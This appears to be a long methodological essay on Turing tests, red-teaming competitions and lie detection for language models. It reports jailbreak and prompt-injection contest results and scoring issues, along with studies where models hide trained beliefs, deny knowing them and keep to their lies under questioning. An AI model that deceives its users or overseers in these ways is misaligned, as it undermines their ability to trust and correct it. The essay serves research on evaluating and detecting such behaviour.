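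| Test | Design | How often the AI passed as human | Lines of questioning with the most accurate verdicts | Lines of questioning with the least accurate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | One witness, 5 minutes, 4,730 games | GPT-4 with its best prompt 49.7%, ELIZA 22% | Using a language other than English, humour, human experiences | Opinions, daily activities, the weather |
| Controlled, 2024 | One witness, 5 minutes, 402 games | GPT-4 54%, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% | Accusing the witness of being an AI (80%), logic and maths (78%), human experiences (75%) | None singled out |
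| Three-party, 2026 | Two witnesses, 5 minutes, 1,023 games | GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMa-3.1 56%, ELIZA 23% | Saying something strange, known jailbreak phrases | The weather, human experiences |
| Three-party replication, 2026 | Two witnesses, 15 minutes, 396 games | GPT-5 59%, LLaMa-3.1 56%, ELIZA 17% | – | – |

Much of the models' success came from the persona prompt, which instructed them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 passed only 36% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 38%. Jones and Bergen mention earlier three-party tests in which interrogators correctly identified older models more than 90% of the time. A question that exposes a model with minimal instructions may therefore fail when the same model has a persona prompt.

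Extra time made little difference. LLaMa-3.1 had the same prompt in both three-party experiments, and its pass rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% with five minutes to 56% with fifteen. That drop could easily be due to chance. In the longer games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

Many interrogators also did little that Turing would have called interrogation. In the five-minute games, a typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator. Small talk came up in 61% of games, and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The tests therefore show how well ordinary people do with the questions that occur to them, and the best questions may work much better.

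### How a good question goes stale

Questions about human experience showed the clearest decline in effectiveness. They were among the most successful in 2023, and interrogators who asked them in 2024 were right 75% of the time. In the three-party test they were among the least successful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily answer such questions because their training data contains so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

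That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was presumably trained on plenty of love stories too, though newer models may make better use of them. Some of the apparent decline could also come from the change of design and from a change in how the researchers sorted the conversations. An interrogator with two witnesses can compare a model's vivid description of falling in love with a bored student's three-word reply, and may decide that the model is the human. In 2024, two people labelled the conversations by hand and agreed on about two thirds of their labels for lines of questioning. The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that GPT-4o labelled those from the three-party test.

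The prompts provide more direct evidence of how questions lose their value. Jones and Bergen developed the 2024 prompt by studying transcripts and verdicts from the public test. It included a list of recent news stories and hit songs, along with instructions to make an educated guess about the weather and not to understand languages the model's character didn't speak. It also included a sentence instructing the model to be bad at maths, which produced the deliberate arithmetic mistakes that Turing had expected from a machine seventy years earlier. Each instruction was a defence against something interrogators had tried.

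These defences were only partly successful. Logic, maths and current events were still among the better subjects to ask about in 2024. A list of news stories can't cover everything, and a model told to be bad at maths may still make mistakes that a person wouldn't. An interrogator who asks about a minor local event or follows up on a wrong answer may therefore identify a model whose instructions cover only the obvious questions.

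Interrogators' beliefs about machines change as well. In the three-party test, some of the most accurate verdicts came from people who decided a witness was human because it didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the models' success to the kinds of mistakes that people make. If more interrogators treat ignorance as a human trait, prompt writers will have more reason to make their models seem ignorant, and the cue could mislead people as colloquial language did in the Finnish test.

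Changes in what interrogators expect of AI have already helped ELIZA pass as human. Some chose it over a real person because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. Expecting a machine to be polite and helpful also helped interrogators recognise GPT-4o. ELIZA passed about as often as GPT-4o without a persona (23% and 21%), although GPT-4o is far more capable.

Strange remarks and jailbreak phrases may be the next to stop working. They might work because they are unlike the conversations a model usually has. A prompt writer can easily prepare a model for a known phrase by telling it how a puzzled teenager would react. Preparing it for every strange remark is harder, so the general approach will probably outlast any particular wording.

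### Did the question cause the right verdict?

The figures in the table don't show that a question helped, because interrogators chose their own questions. Accusations are the clearest example. In 2024, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time. Suppose 50 interrogators become suspicious halfway through a conversation, and 40 of them are right. If all 50 then accuse the witness and ignore the reply, they will be right 80% of the time even though the accusation helped none of them. Jones and Bergen recognise the problem and call their data "purely correlational".

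Skilled interrogators may also prefer certain questions. Someone who knows what a jailbreak is probably knows other things about language models, and might have reached the right verdict through ordinary small talk. Jones and Bergen say they can't tell whether the jailbreaks and strange remarks were effective or whether the people who used them were skilful anyway. The students in the three-party test were more accurate than the Prolific workers with every line of questioning except one, so their advantage did not come mainly from their choice of subject.

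The witness can also influence which questions an interrogator asks. ELIZA often responds so oddly that an interrogator may be tempted to test it with arithmetic or accuse it outright of being a machine. ELIZA is also fairly easy to catch, and a tactic used mostly on easily caught witnesses will look more effective than one used equally on all witnesses.

Luck is another possible explanation, because Jones and Bergen compared more than a dozen types of question and some were rare. The 2024 pass rates imply that interrogators were right about 60% of the time overall. If 20 tactics each had a true accuracy of 60% and appeared in 30 games, the luckiest would typically score about 77% and the unluckiest about 43%. All knowledge and reasoning questions together appeared in only about 13% of the 2024 games, or roughly 52, so luck could easily have produced the 78% for logic and maths.

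The results for questions about human experience are harder to dismiss in this way, since these questions did well in two separate tests before they did badly in a third. Questions about the weather did badly in 2023 and in the three-party test, so they are a poor choice for anyone with only four questions to ask. The case for jailbreaks and strange remarks is weaker because it depends on one experiment in which few people used them.

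### Knowledge, practice and common ground

In 2023, interrogators who said they knew more about language models were more accurate. Most of the difference was between people who knew nothing and people who knew something. Jones and Bergen predicted the same result in the controlled 2024 test but did not find it. Most of the 2024 interrogators had some knowledge, so the most useful facts may have become common knowledge by then. The social media volunteers may also have differed from the Prolific workers in other ways.

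Players in the public test also improved with practice. One middling GPT-4 prompt passed in 43% of interrogators' first games, and the published totals imply that it passed in only about 28% of later games. The most successful prompt fell from 51% to about 43%. Experienced players also got better at recognising humans. This suggests they had not merely learned to answer "AI" more often because most witnesses were machines, since that would have made them worse at recognising humans.

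The public test can't prove that practice caused the improvement. Nearly half of the players stopped after one game, and those who stayed may have been more talented or more interested. The statistical model partly adjusted for differences between players, but people who expected to improve may also have been more likely to keep playing.

No factor consistently predicted accuracy in the three-party test. Jones and Bergen found that the Prolific workers became more accurate over the rounds, and that their accuracy was related to gender and to how intelligent they thought AI was. None of this held for the students. Students who thought they had been accurate tended to be right, but this was not true of the Prolific workers. Older interrogators had been less accurate in 2024, but age had no significant effect in either group this time. The 15-minute replication found no effect of age, gender,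 education, knowledge of language models or use of chatbots.

However, the interrogators had little chance to learn. In the three-party test, they had only four rounds, each against a different type of AI witness, and did not find out after a round whether they had been right. In the replication, each interrogator had only two rounds. These experiments are good evidence that ordinary familiarity with chatbots doesn't help much, but weak evidence about how much serious practice could help.

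The largest difference was between students and Prolific workers. The published counts imply that students were right in about 61% of their games and Prolific workers in about 47%, although both groups faced nearly the same mix of machines. The UC San Diego researchers suggest that shared knowledge of the campus may have helped the students, but the students were also about 18 years younger on average and may have differed in motivation. Even the students took GPT-4.5, the best model, for a fellow student in 69% of its games.

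### Asking and reading

Rathi and colleagues found that people who questioned a witness did only slightly better than people who read the conversation afterwards, 64% to 60%. If skill lies in asking, the gap should be much larger. Their earlier experiment had shown a wider gap, but this one is the better test because it drew both groups from the same students during the same period.

Questioners did better than readers only with the AI witnesses, recognising 60% of them against the readers' 53%. Readers did slightly better with humans (73% against 71%). The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was therefore 31 points for questioners and 26 for readers. Readers agreed with the questioner's verdict 68% of the time, up from 55% in the earlier experiment. People with similar backgrounds may look for similar signs and so learn more from each other's questions.

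Questioners and readers will score about the same if the questions reveal a great deal, and also if they reveal very little. Levine's students, for example, scored almost as high as the federal agents they watched on tape, because the agents' questions had drawn out such revealing answers. The gap between questioners and readers measures the benefit of having asked the questions oneself. It is almost no guide to how good the questions were, so a small gap doesn't show that asking is overrated.

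The low scores suggest that in San Diego they mostly weren't. Rathi and colleagues also say the models may have been good enough to withstand questioning, and the results for the GPT-4o witness with the casual, misspelling persona partly support this. Readers took it for human 84% of the time, more often than they did real people. They were paying attention, since they recognised ELIZA in 88% of cases. The same persona also fooled most of the questioners, whose results appear in the final version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025).

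The readers judged far more conversations than anyone in the three-party test, but they got no feedback and were no more accurate towards the end than at the beginning. Someone who believes that slang signals a human author can apply that rule fifty times without discovering that it is wrong. Practice in the public test may have worked better because players could choose new questions, or because the people who kept playing were different to begin with.

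Rathi and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the same conversations, a setup called an inverted Turing test. It was right only 49% of the time. It called 81% of the witnesses human, so it recognised 92% of the humans but only 25% of the machines. Its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate was 17 points, which is better than the zero expected from guessing but worse than either group of students. It relied on politeness and perfect grammar as signs of a machine even more than the students did, and it judged the informal GPT-4o witness to be human 95% of the time. GPT-4o showed no special ability to recognise its own writing in these conditions, though newer models may be better judges.

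### Questions that catch mistakes

The best models now answer nearly every easy question correctly, which is a problem for an interrogator who wants to expose a model's errors and doesn't care whether it seems human. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, contains 544 questions that people find simple and on which a wrong answer would be surprising. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

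*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test whose questions come in families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants. The best of them on this stricter measure, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

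Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model has a chance p of answering each of four questions correctly, and its mistakes are independent, then:

chance of getting all four right = p⁴

With p at 97%, the result is about 89%, not far above the reported average. If the same few families had caused all the mistakes, the strict score would have stayed much closer to 97%. The errors therefore seem to be scattered, and a model that passes one version of a question may well fail the next. An interrogator who asks such a model one easy question has about a 3% chance of exposing an error, compared with about 14% for one who asks four versions of it.

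Repeating a question and rewording it test different things, however. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes between how much a model's behaviour varies across runs of the same prompt and how much it varies when irrelevant details change. If a model miscounts the mugs in one run out of ten, whatever the wording, repeating the question will eventually reveal the problem. But if it miscounts only when the mugs are on a different table, repeating the original question will never reveal it. An interrogator who doesn't know which weakness to expect has to both repeat the question and vary its details.

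The subject of a question also matters, and models now do worst on questions that require visual perception. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *TuringSpace* (2026) found something similar with interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles like those websites use to keep programs out. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Of the leading models' failures, 57% came from misreading the screen, most often by misjudging depth, and none came from clicking in the wrong place. The San Diego interrogators could send only text, so they could not ask visual questions.

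But questions about space can be harder for people than for models. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people at judging how objects in a scene relate to each other (94% to 87%) and whether objects were within a certain distance (86% to 71%). People often answered as if an object had not moved when it had. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, an interrogator who treated a wrong answer to such a question as the sign of a machine would probably label more people than models as machines.

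Even a question that people nearly always get right may be little help in telling whether a person or a machine is answering. If people failed 1% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and a leading model failed 3%, a wrong answer would have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a machine, but the model would give one only three times in a hundred. A correct answer would have a ratio of 0.98, which makes it almost useless as evidence. Such questions are a good way to show that a model is unreliable, but they rarely help an interrogator identify a witness as a model.

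Questions that catch mistakes become less useful over time too, and benchmark makers try to slow this down. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their questions, which makes it harder for the rest to end up in training data. Google has also started a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding more tasks that leading models fail, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. *HumanSightBench* (2026) dropped visual questions that had become too easy for its screening models. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it also makes a model's failure rate depend partly on which questions were dropped. If models fail a third of such a test, they don't necessarily fail a third of ordinary visual questions.

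### Assigning questions at random

An experiment could separate the effect of a question from the skill of the people who choose to ask it. Jones and Bergen have proposed instructing interrogators to use particular techniques. Interrogators in the San Diego tests received no such instructions. Researchers would randomly assign interrogators to ask about human experience, make strange remarks or talk about whatever they like. This would spread skilled interrogators evenly across the groups and prevent anyone from saving a tactic for witnesses they already suspected. The analysis would have to count everyone in their assigned group, including those who ignored their instructions, because people who follow instructions may be better interrogators.

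Such an experiment would need about 385 independent games for each tactic to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%, or about 90 to detect a rise from 50% to 70%. Researchers would also do better to test three or four tactics named in advance, because if they tested twenty, at least one would nearly always appear to work by chance.

A second group could read the conversations without knowing that the questioners had been assigned tactics. If readers did better with the conversations from one tactic, that tactic would be drawing out more revealing answers. If only the questioners did better, the tactic might work by helping them think of a good follow-up or pay closer attention.

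Measuring how quickly questions stop working would require the same interrogators to test old and new models in the same month, with the same persona prompt. Companies make this difficult when they withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, but anyone with enough computing power can keep running a model like LLaMa-3.1, whose weights are public. If questions about human experience still exposed the old model but not the new one, their decline would probably be due to better models. If they failed against both, either interrogators had changed or the questions had never been as good as the 75% figure suggested.

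## Do people differ reliably, and how can the difference be measured?

Assigning questions at random could show which questions work, but not whether some people would do well with any question. Almost every experiment with human interrogators has a top scorer. That person may be more skilled than the others, or may only have been luckier or made more attempts.

### How lucky a guesser can get

Suppose someone questions ten witnesses and guesses each time whether the witness is a human or a machine, with an even chance of being right. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong verdicts. Of these, 120 contain exactly seven right verdicts, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten, so:

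chance of at least 7 right out of 10 = (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 17%

If 100 people guess, about 17 will score 70% or more, and a researcher looking only at the scores could mistake them for experts. A second test identifies most of them as guessers, since only about 3 of the 17 are likely to score that high again.

Retesting matters most when skill is rare. Suppose 10 people in 100 are right 70% of the time and the other 90 guess. About 15 guessers will pass the first test but only 6 or 7 skilled people, so most of the people who pass will be guessers. About 4 skilled people and 3 guessers will also pass a second test. Skilled people are then the majority, but the two tests have excluded more than half of them. A longer test would exclude fewer. With 100 verdicts and a pass mark of 60, about 99% of the skilled people would pass and only 3% of the guessers.

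People probably don't divide so neatly into experts and guessers. If their true accuracy varies by degrees, the best sign of it is that those who do well on one test tend to do well on the next. How strongly two equally long tests should correlate depends on how much of the spread in scores is real:

expected correlation = variance of true accuracy ÷ (variance of true accuracy + variance due to luck)

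Suppose people are right 60% of the time on average, and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected correlation between two tests of the same people is 0.09 with ten verdicts per test, 0.34 with 50, 0.51 with 100 and 0.81 with 400. Interrogators in the San Diego three-party test had four rounds each, which gives 0.04. A test that short could easily miss stable differences between people, which may be one reason the study found no consistent predictors of accuracy.

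An interrogator can also get lucky with the witnesses they are assigned. In lie-detection research, the people being judged vary much more than the judges do, and the same may well be true of human witnesses in a Turing test. Someone who meets three chatty, eccentric humans has an easier time than someone who meets three bored ones. For a fair comparison, interrogators have to face the same witnesses, or so many that the differences even out.

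### Skilled or just busy?

Red-teaming exercises involve far more attempts than Turing tests, so luck should matter less. But participants usually decide how many attempts to make, and some make vastly more than others.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example at Anthropic, which paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make language models say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts. About 50 of them made some 80% of these, averaging more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30.

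Ganguli and colleagues then estimated how effective each participant was, using a statistical model that controlled for the language model each participant had faced, how harmful their stated aim was and which platform had recruited them. The researchers assigned the language models at random, so participants couldn't pick easy targets. They found that some participants were particularly effective.

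This is better evidence of real differences than a list of top scorers, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers did not report whether the same people were still effective later. The effectiveness score also came from a program that had learned what counts as harmful from the red-teamers' own choices between pairs of replies, so the most prolific workers probably had a large influence on how they were scored.

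Later competitions were much bigger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the AI security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The paper calls the participants expert red-teamers, but its main results are about models, scenarios and types of attack. It does not report how the successes were distributed among participants or what the top performers did differently.

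*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed Gray Swan's next large dataset, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, 8,648 of them successful. The top 50 users accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. The researchers think this suggests that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

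Differences in the number of attempts could explain the figures at least as well as differences in skill. If the same 50 people led both rankings, they averaged about 4,800 attempts and 152 successes each, while everyone else averaged 79 attempts and 2.5 successes. The top 50 would then have made about sixty times as many attempts as the others but succeeded at the same rate, about 3.2%.

That doesn't prove they had no special skill. Participants could switch freely between models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the busiest people spent more of their time on the hardest models, an average success rate would be impressive. There may also have been large differences within the top 50. The paper does not give individual success rates, though the competition's records could presumably supply them.

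A third competition provides the best evidence that some people are consistently better. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes a ten-day contest with 11 challenges, run by the cybersecurity companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. Of the 217 active teams, 98.2% solved the first challenge and 34.1% the last. The first figure is inflated because only teams that had solved at least one challenge counted as active. Among all 504 registrants, 42.3% solved the first challenge and 14.7% the last.

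It is more revealing to check whether success on some challenges predicts success on others. This can be calculated from figures in Bozdemir and colleagues. Of the 123 teams that solved all ten challenges other than the final one, 72 (59%) also solved the final one, compared with 2 of the 94 teams that missed at least one of the ten. The paper itself reports that 73 of the 124 teams with at least ten solves solved the final challenge, compared with 1 of the other 93, but that comparison is partly circular because the final challenge counts towards the ten.

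Some of this gap reflects effort, because half of those 94 teams never opened the final challenge. But among the 47 that did, the success rate was still about 4%. Luck can't plausibly explain such a large difference. Having a free week or more teammates could explain some of it, since the paper uses "teams" and "players" for the same 217 entrants. All the challenges took place within the same ten days, so the result shows that people were consistent across challenges but doesn't show whether they would do equally well a year later.

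### What to count

Scoring people affects how they behave, particularly when money is involved. Crowdworkers in the Anthropic study were paid according to how many conversations they completed, and some sensibly saved time by writing one template and changing a couple of words each time, even though this was a poor way to look for flaws.

Counting successes has the same problem. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks only when they had identical text and targeted the same model and scenario, so changing one word was enough to make an attack count again. They later found groups of nearly identical attacks in a sample of 2,679 successful ones. The largest group contained 63 attacks from a single user, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Finding an attack that works so widely is impressive, but counting it as 63 separate successes overstates the achievement.

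Dividing successes by attempts removes the reward for volume, but it encourages people to choose easy targets and stick with a trick that works. Someone who explores unfamiliar weaknesses will fail more often and look less skilled. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Dividing the 2025 competition's successes by its attempts gives about 3.4%, while *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average of 12.7%, based on user sessions.

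Persistence can even be mistaken for sophisticated technique. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that when 160 unaltered requests were each sent to an older Llama model up to 50 times, 83% succeeded at least once. That is close to the 88% an earlier study reported for the best of 17 elaborate methods, although the two studies judged success somewhat differently. Testers should therefore all get the same number of tries, and a success should count for more if it can be repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

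Counting distinct weaknesses rewards exploration, but somebody has to decide when two attacks exploit the same weakness. Gray Swan's researchers grouped attacks by the similarity of their text, with a threshold of 0.9 in 2025 and 0.8 in 2026. A higher threshold splits the same attacks into more groups. Testers who know the rule could also inflate their scores by rewording an old attack until it counts as new.

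Weighting successes by severity discourages people from collecting trivial ones, but it favours shocking results over subtle ones, and people disagree about what is severe. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,000 of the attempts on a five-point scale. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was low, with a kappa of 0.32, and rose only to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to tell whether dangerous-sounding instructions would work. Sometimes the request itself isn't forbidden. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined ten political requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of AI companies' policies, and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered.

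Time to first success depends on when the clock starts. In the Hack The Box contest, the median was 13.6 hours from the start of the competition but about 19 minutes from when a team first opened a challenge. The number of teams that took more than a day fell from 68 by the first measure to 11 by the second, because most of the apparently slow teams had started late. Even when timing starts at the opening of a challenge, it favours people who begin with a well-known trick, as many of the experts in Yu and colleagues' study did, over those who look for something new.

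All of these scores ignore false alarms, which an auditing test can count only if some of its models have no hidden problem. If the test includes such models, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is a fairer score. But it gives a percentage point of missed problems the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, and missing a saboteur may be much worse than wasting a week investigating a harmless model.

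It also ignores how confident people are. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, takes this into account:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

Each auditor states the probability that the model was hiding something. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. If the model is innocent, an auditor who said 100% gets a penalty of 1, one who said 70% gets 0.49, and one who said 50% gets 0.25. Auditors minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. They can still get a fairly low penalty by saying 50% every time, so a useful test has to check whether they do better than that.

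Mistakes by whoever decides what counts as a success distort the comparison further. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the relationship for attacks on two AI systems, and it applies equally to two testers:

share judged successful = hit rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

A hit is a real success that the judge recognises, and a false alarm is a failure that the judge accepts as a success. In the paper's example, attacks on both systems really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But attacks appear to succeed 46% of the time against one system and 60% against the other, because the judge's hit and false alarm rates differ between the two. Two equally good testers could appear to differ by as much if one tends to draw out replies that fool the judge. When real successes are rare, testers who make more attempts can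 also look more skilled, because a judge who wrongly accepts 1% of failures will credit someone with about ten successes for a thousand failed attempts.

### Rating people and targets together

No way of counting is fair if one person attacks weak models and another attacks strong ones. Educational testing has the same problem when students sit different exams, and a common solution is the Rasch model, which places people and questions on one scale. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, used it to rate AI models that set mathematics problems for each other. In a red-teaming contest, the equivalent would be:

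chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

The chance of success depends only on the difference between skill and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when skill is one unit higher, and 27% when skill is one unit lower.

Suppose Ana succeeds in 50% of her attempts against a target of difficulty 1, while Ben succeeds in 27% of his against a target of difficulty 3. Ana has the higher success rate, but her estimated skill is 1 and Ben's is 2. The model predicts that Ben would succeed 73% of the time against Ana's target, and Ana 12% of the time against his.

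Nobody knows the targets' difficulties in advance, so a computer program estimates them together with each person's skill. It starts with provisional values and adjusts them until the predicted chances of success fit the recorded successes and failures as well as possible. Only the differences between values affect the predictions, so the researchers fix one value as a reference point. Groups also need to attempt some of the same targets. If Ana's group and Ben's group have no targets in common and Ben's does worse, the researchers can't tell whether his group had harder targets or less skill.

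Transfer experiments by Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the target model is worth measuring. They took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate in the competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. None of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A person who beats Opus once may therefore have shown more skill than one who beats Qwen several times.

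Targets that are too easy or too hard add little information to a rating model. Xu and colleagues found that all solvers got the same 39% or so of the problems right, so those problems could not be used to tell who was better. In the Hack The Box contest, 72 teams earned perfect scores. Those teams were good, but the contest had no harder challenges to show which of them was best.

The formula also needs a change before it can rate judges in a Turing test. A red-teamer with no skill may never succeed, but a judge with no skill will still be right about half the time if half the witnesses are machines. The chance of a correct verdict should therefore start at 50% and rise towards 100%:

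chance of a correct verdict = 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

Some competitions instead use Elo ratings, the chess system that updates each player's rating after every game. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for ranking AI models, notes that these ratings can depend on the order of the contests. The platform avoids this by fitting all the results at once, as the Rasch model does.

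Both methods assume that one number can adequately describe a person. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study of about 200 chess programs in which a standard model of this kind did not fit the results well. It may not fit interrogators either. In the 2026 competition, the most successful strategies differed between families of AI models, so Ana might be better against Claude and Ben against Gemini. A single rating would hide this difference. Ratings also look more certain than they are if the rating model treats 63 near-copies of one attack as 63 independent successes, so counting each person's result on each target once would be safer.

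### A study that could settle it

The competitions don't show whether the same people would do well again months later, whether they would do well against an unfamiliar model, or whether people who are good at eliciting are also good at identifying and auditing. One study could test all three, though it would have to be large.

The researchers might recruit 240 people: 80 with strong competition results, 80 who test models for a living and 80 ordinary chatbot users. Everyone would be tested twice, three months apart, with new witnesses and targets the second time. They would have the same tools and time limits, and would receive the same base pay however many messages they sent, plus a bonus for accuracy.

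In each round, every participant would:

- question 50 witnesses for five minutes each, half of them human, and state the probability that each is a machine
- try to make models break a harmless rule, such as not revealing a code word, in 20 scenarios with at most 15 messages each
- audit eight models for 45 minutes each, knowing that some have nothing hidden, and give one description of any suspected behaviour together with a level of confidence

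The researchers would rerun every successful elicitation several times, and people who didn't know the participants' names or backgrounds would judge the results. The study would take each participant about 14 hours per round, or nearly 7,000 hours altogether.

To test stability, the researchers would compare scores from the two rounds. With 50 verdicts each and the modest differences assumed earlier, even a perfectly stable skill at identifying would produce a correlation of only about 0.34. With 240 people, that would be easy to distinguish from zero, because the margin of error would be about ±0.11. The researchers should also check how well people's scores on one half of a round predict their scores on the other, adjusting for the shorter tests. If people are consistent within a round but not after three months, the consistency within a round probably reflects something temporary, such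 as their mood or how much they knew about that month's models.

To test whether skill carries across models, the researchers would use four models from different developers and keep them unchanged throughout. Each participant would question two randomly chosen models in the first round, then one of those two and one new model in the second. If first-round scores predict success with the new model as well as with the familiar one, the skill is general. If they predict success only with the familiar model, people have mostly learned how a particular model behaves and may have to start again whenever a developer replaces it.

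Comparing the three tasks requires a correction, because noisy tests make any relationship look weaker:

true correlation ≈ observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

A test's reliability is the correlation expected between two equivalent versions of it. If scores for identifying and eliciting correlate at 0.20, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.34 and 0.50, the true correlation after correcting for unreliability is about 0.49, which would suggest two related but distinct skills. A value near 1 would suggest a single skill, and a value near 0 would mean that a company could not use a jailbreaking contest to choose its auditors. The auditing result would be the least certain because eight models per round is a short test.

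A high correlation could still arise because clever or conscientious people do better at most things. The participants should also take a reasoning test and do a tedious, unrelated task such as proofreading. If these predict success as well as the interrogation scores do, there may be no special skill of interrogating AI systems. Xu and colleagues found that the AI model best at solving problems was not the best at writing them, which gives some reason to expect separate skills, at least among machines.

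## Do methods for questioning people work on models?

In a study by Levine and colleagues, federal agents questioned students who knew whether anyone had cheated. The cheaters wanted to look innocent, had to work to hide the cheating, and were the same people throughout. Police methods rely on all of these conditions, but someone interrogating a language model has to check whether each one holds.

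### Memory

A thief interviewed a week after a museum theft will still remember it. A language model can reread everything in its current conversation, but it takes nothing into a new one unless the software around it supplies notes. Someone who opens a new chat and asks why the model deleted a file last week may get a fluent explanation that is only a guess.

Notes also matter within a single task. When the task grows too long, the software has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The summary then serves as the model's memory of its earlier work, and anyone who can edit the summary can alter that memory.

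Habits from training are harder to ask about, because a model may have learned a habit without learning anything it could report. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. They think the model is probably reacting to the name, as an opossum plays dead, and not trying to make Alice believe anything. If so, it isn't hiding anything that an interrogator could get it to reveal.

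Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to believe that the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. They then asked one model to translate a few sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The model used the feminine endings, but when they asked it directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Their most consistent models used the intended gender in 78% of such indirect tests. An earlier model from Cywiński and colleagues was supposed to treat the user as a woman but assumed the user was a man in 23% of the tests, so it may never have firmly held the belief it was hiding.

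The translation is similar to withholding the door log, because the model has to use what it knows before anyone asks about it. But a model without that knowledge also has to choose an ending in French, so the interrogator needs many such questions and an ordinary model for comparison.

### Effort

Interviewers who ask for a story in reverse order hope to overload the liar, but a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word whether the sentence is true or false, and it doesn't get tired. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 stood by its lies more than 80% of the time under further questioning, although nobody had told it to. When they asked whether it had just lied, it never said that it had.

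They looked instead for indirect traces of lying. First they told GPT-3.5 to lie in answer to questions that it normally got right, which separated lies from ignorance. Then they asked a fixed yes/no question that had nothing to do with the lie, recorded the answer, rewound the conversation to the moment after the lie and asked another. They had 48 such questions. Some were about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Others were about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and the rest were ambiguous or meaningless, including one in an invented language. A simple classifier combined the answers:

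probability of a lie = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

Each x is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The program learned the weights w and the constant b from 70% of 2,560 examples of lies and honest answers, and the other 30% were for testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't know why a liar would answer a nonsense question differently, but the method didn't require them to know.

They measured success with the AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

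| What the model lied about, or why | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to lie, on subjects new to the classifier | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one subject only | 0.98 |
| A different model, Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.80 |
| Role-play in which lying served a goal, such as making a sale | 0.76 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer the user had suggested | 0.42 |

The last two rows matter most, because few people who worry about dishonest AI are picturing a model that was told to lie about trivia. The classifier did better when it used the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of the answer alone, which raised the AUC for agreement to 0.74. But an ordinary chat window doesn't show those probabilities.

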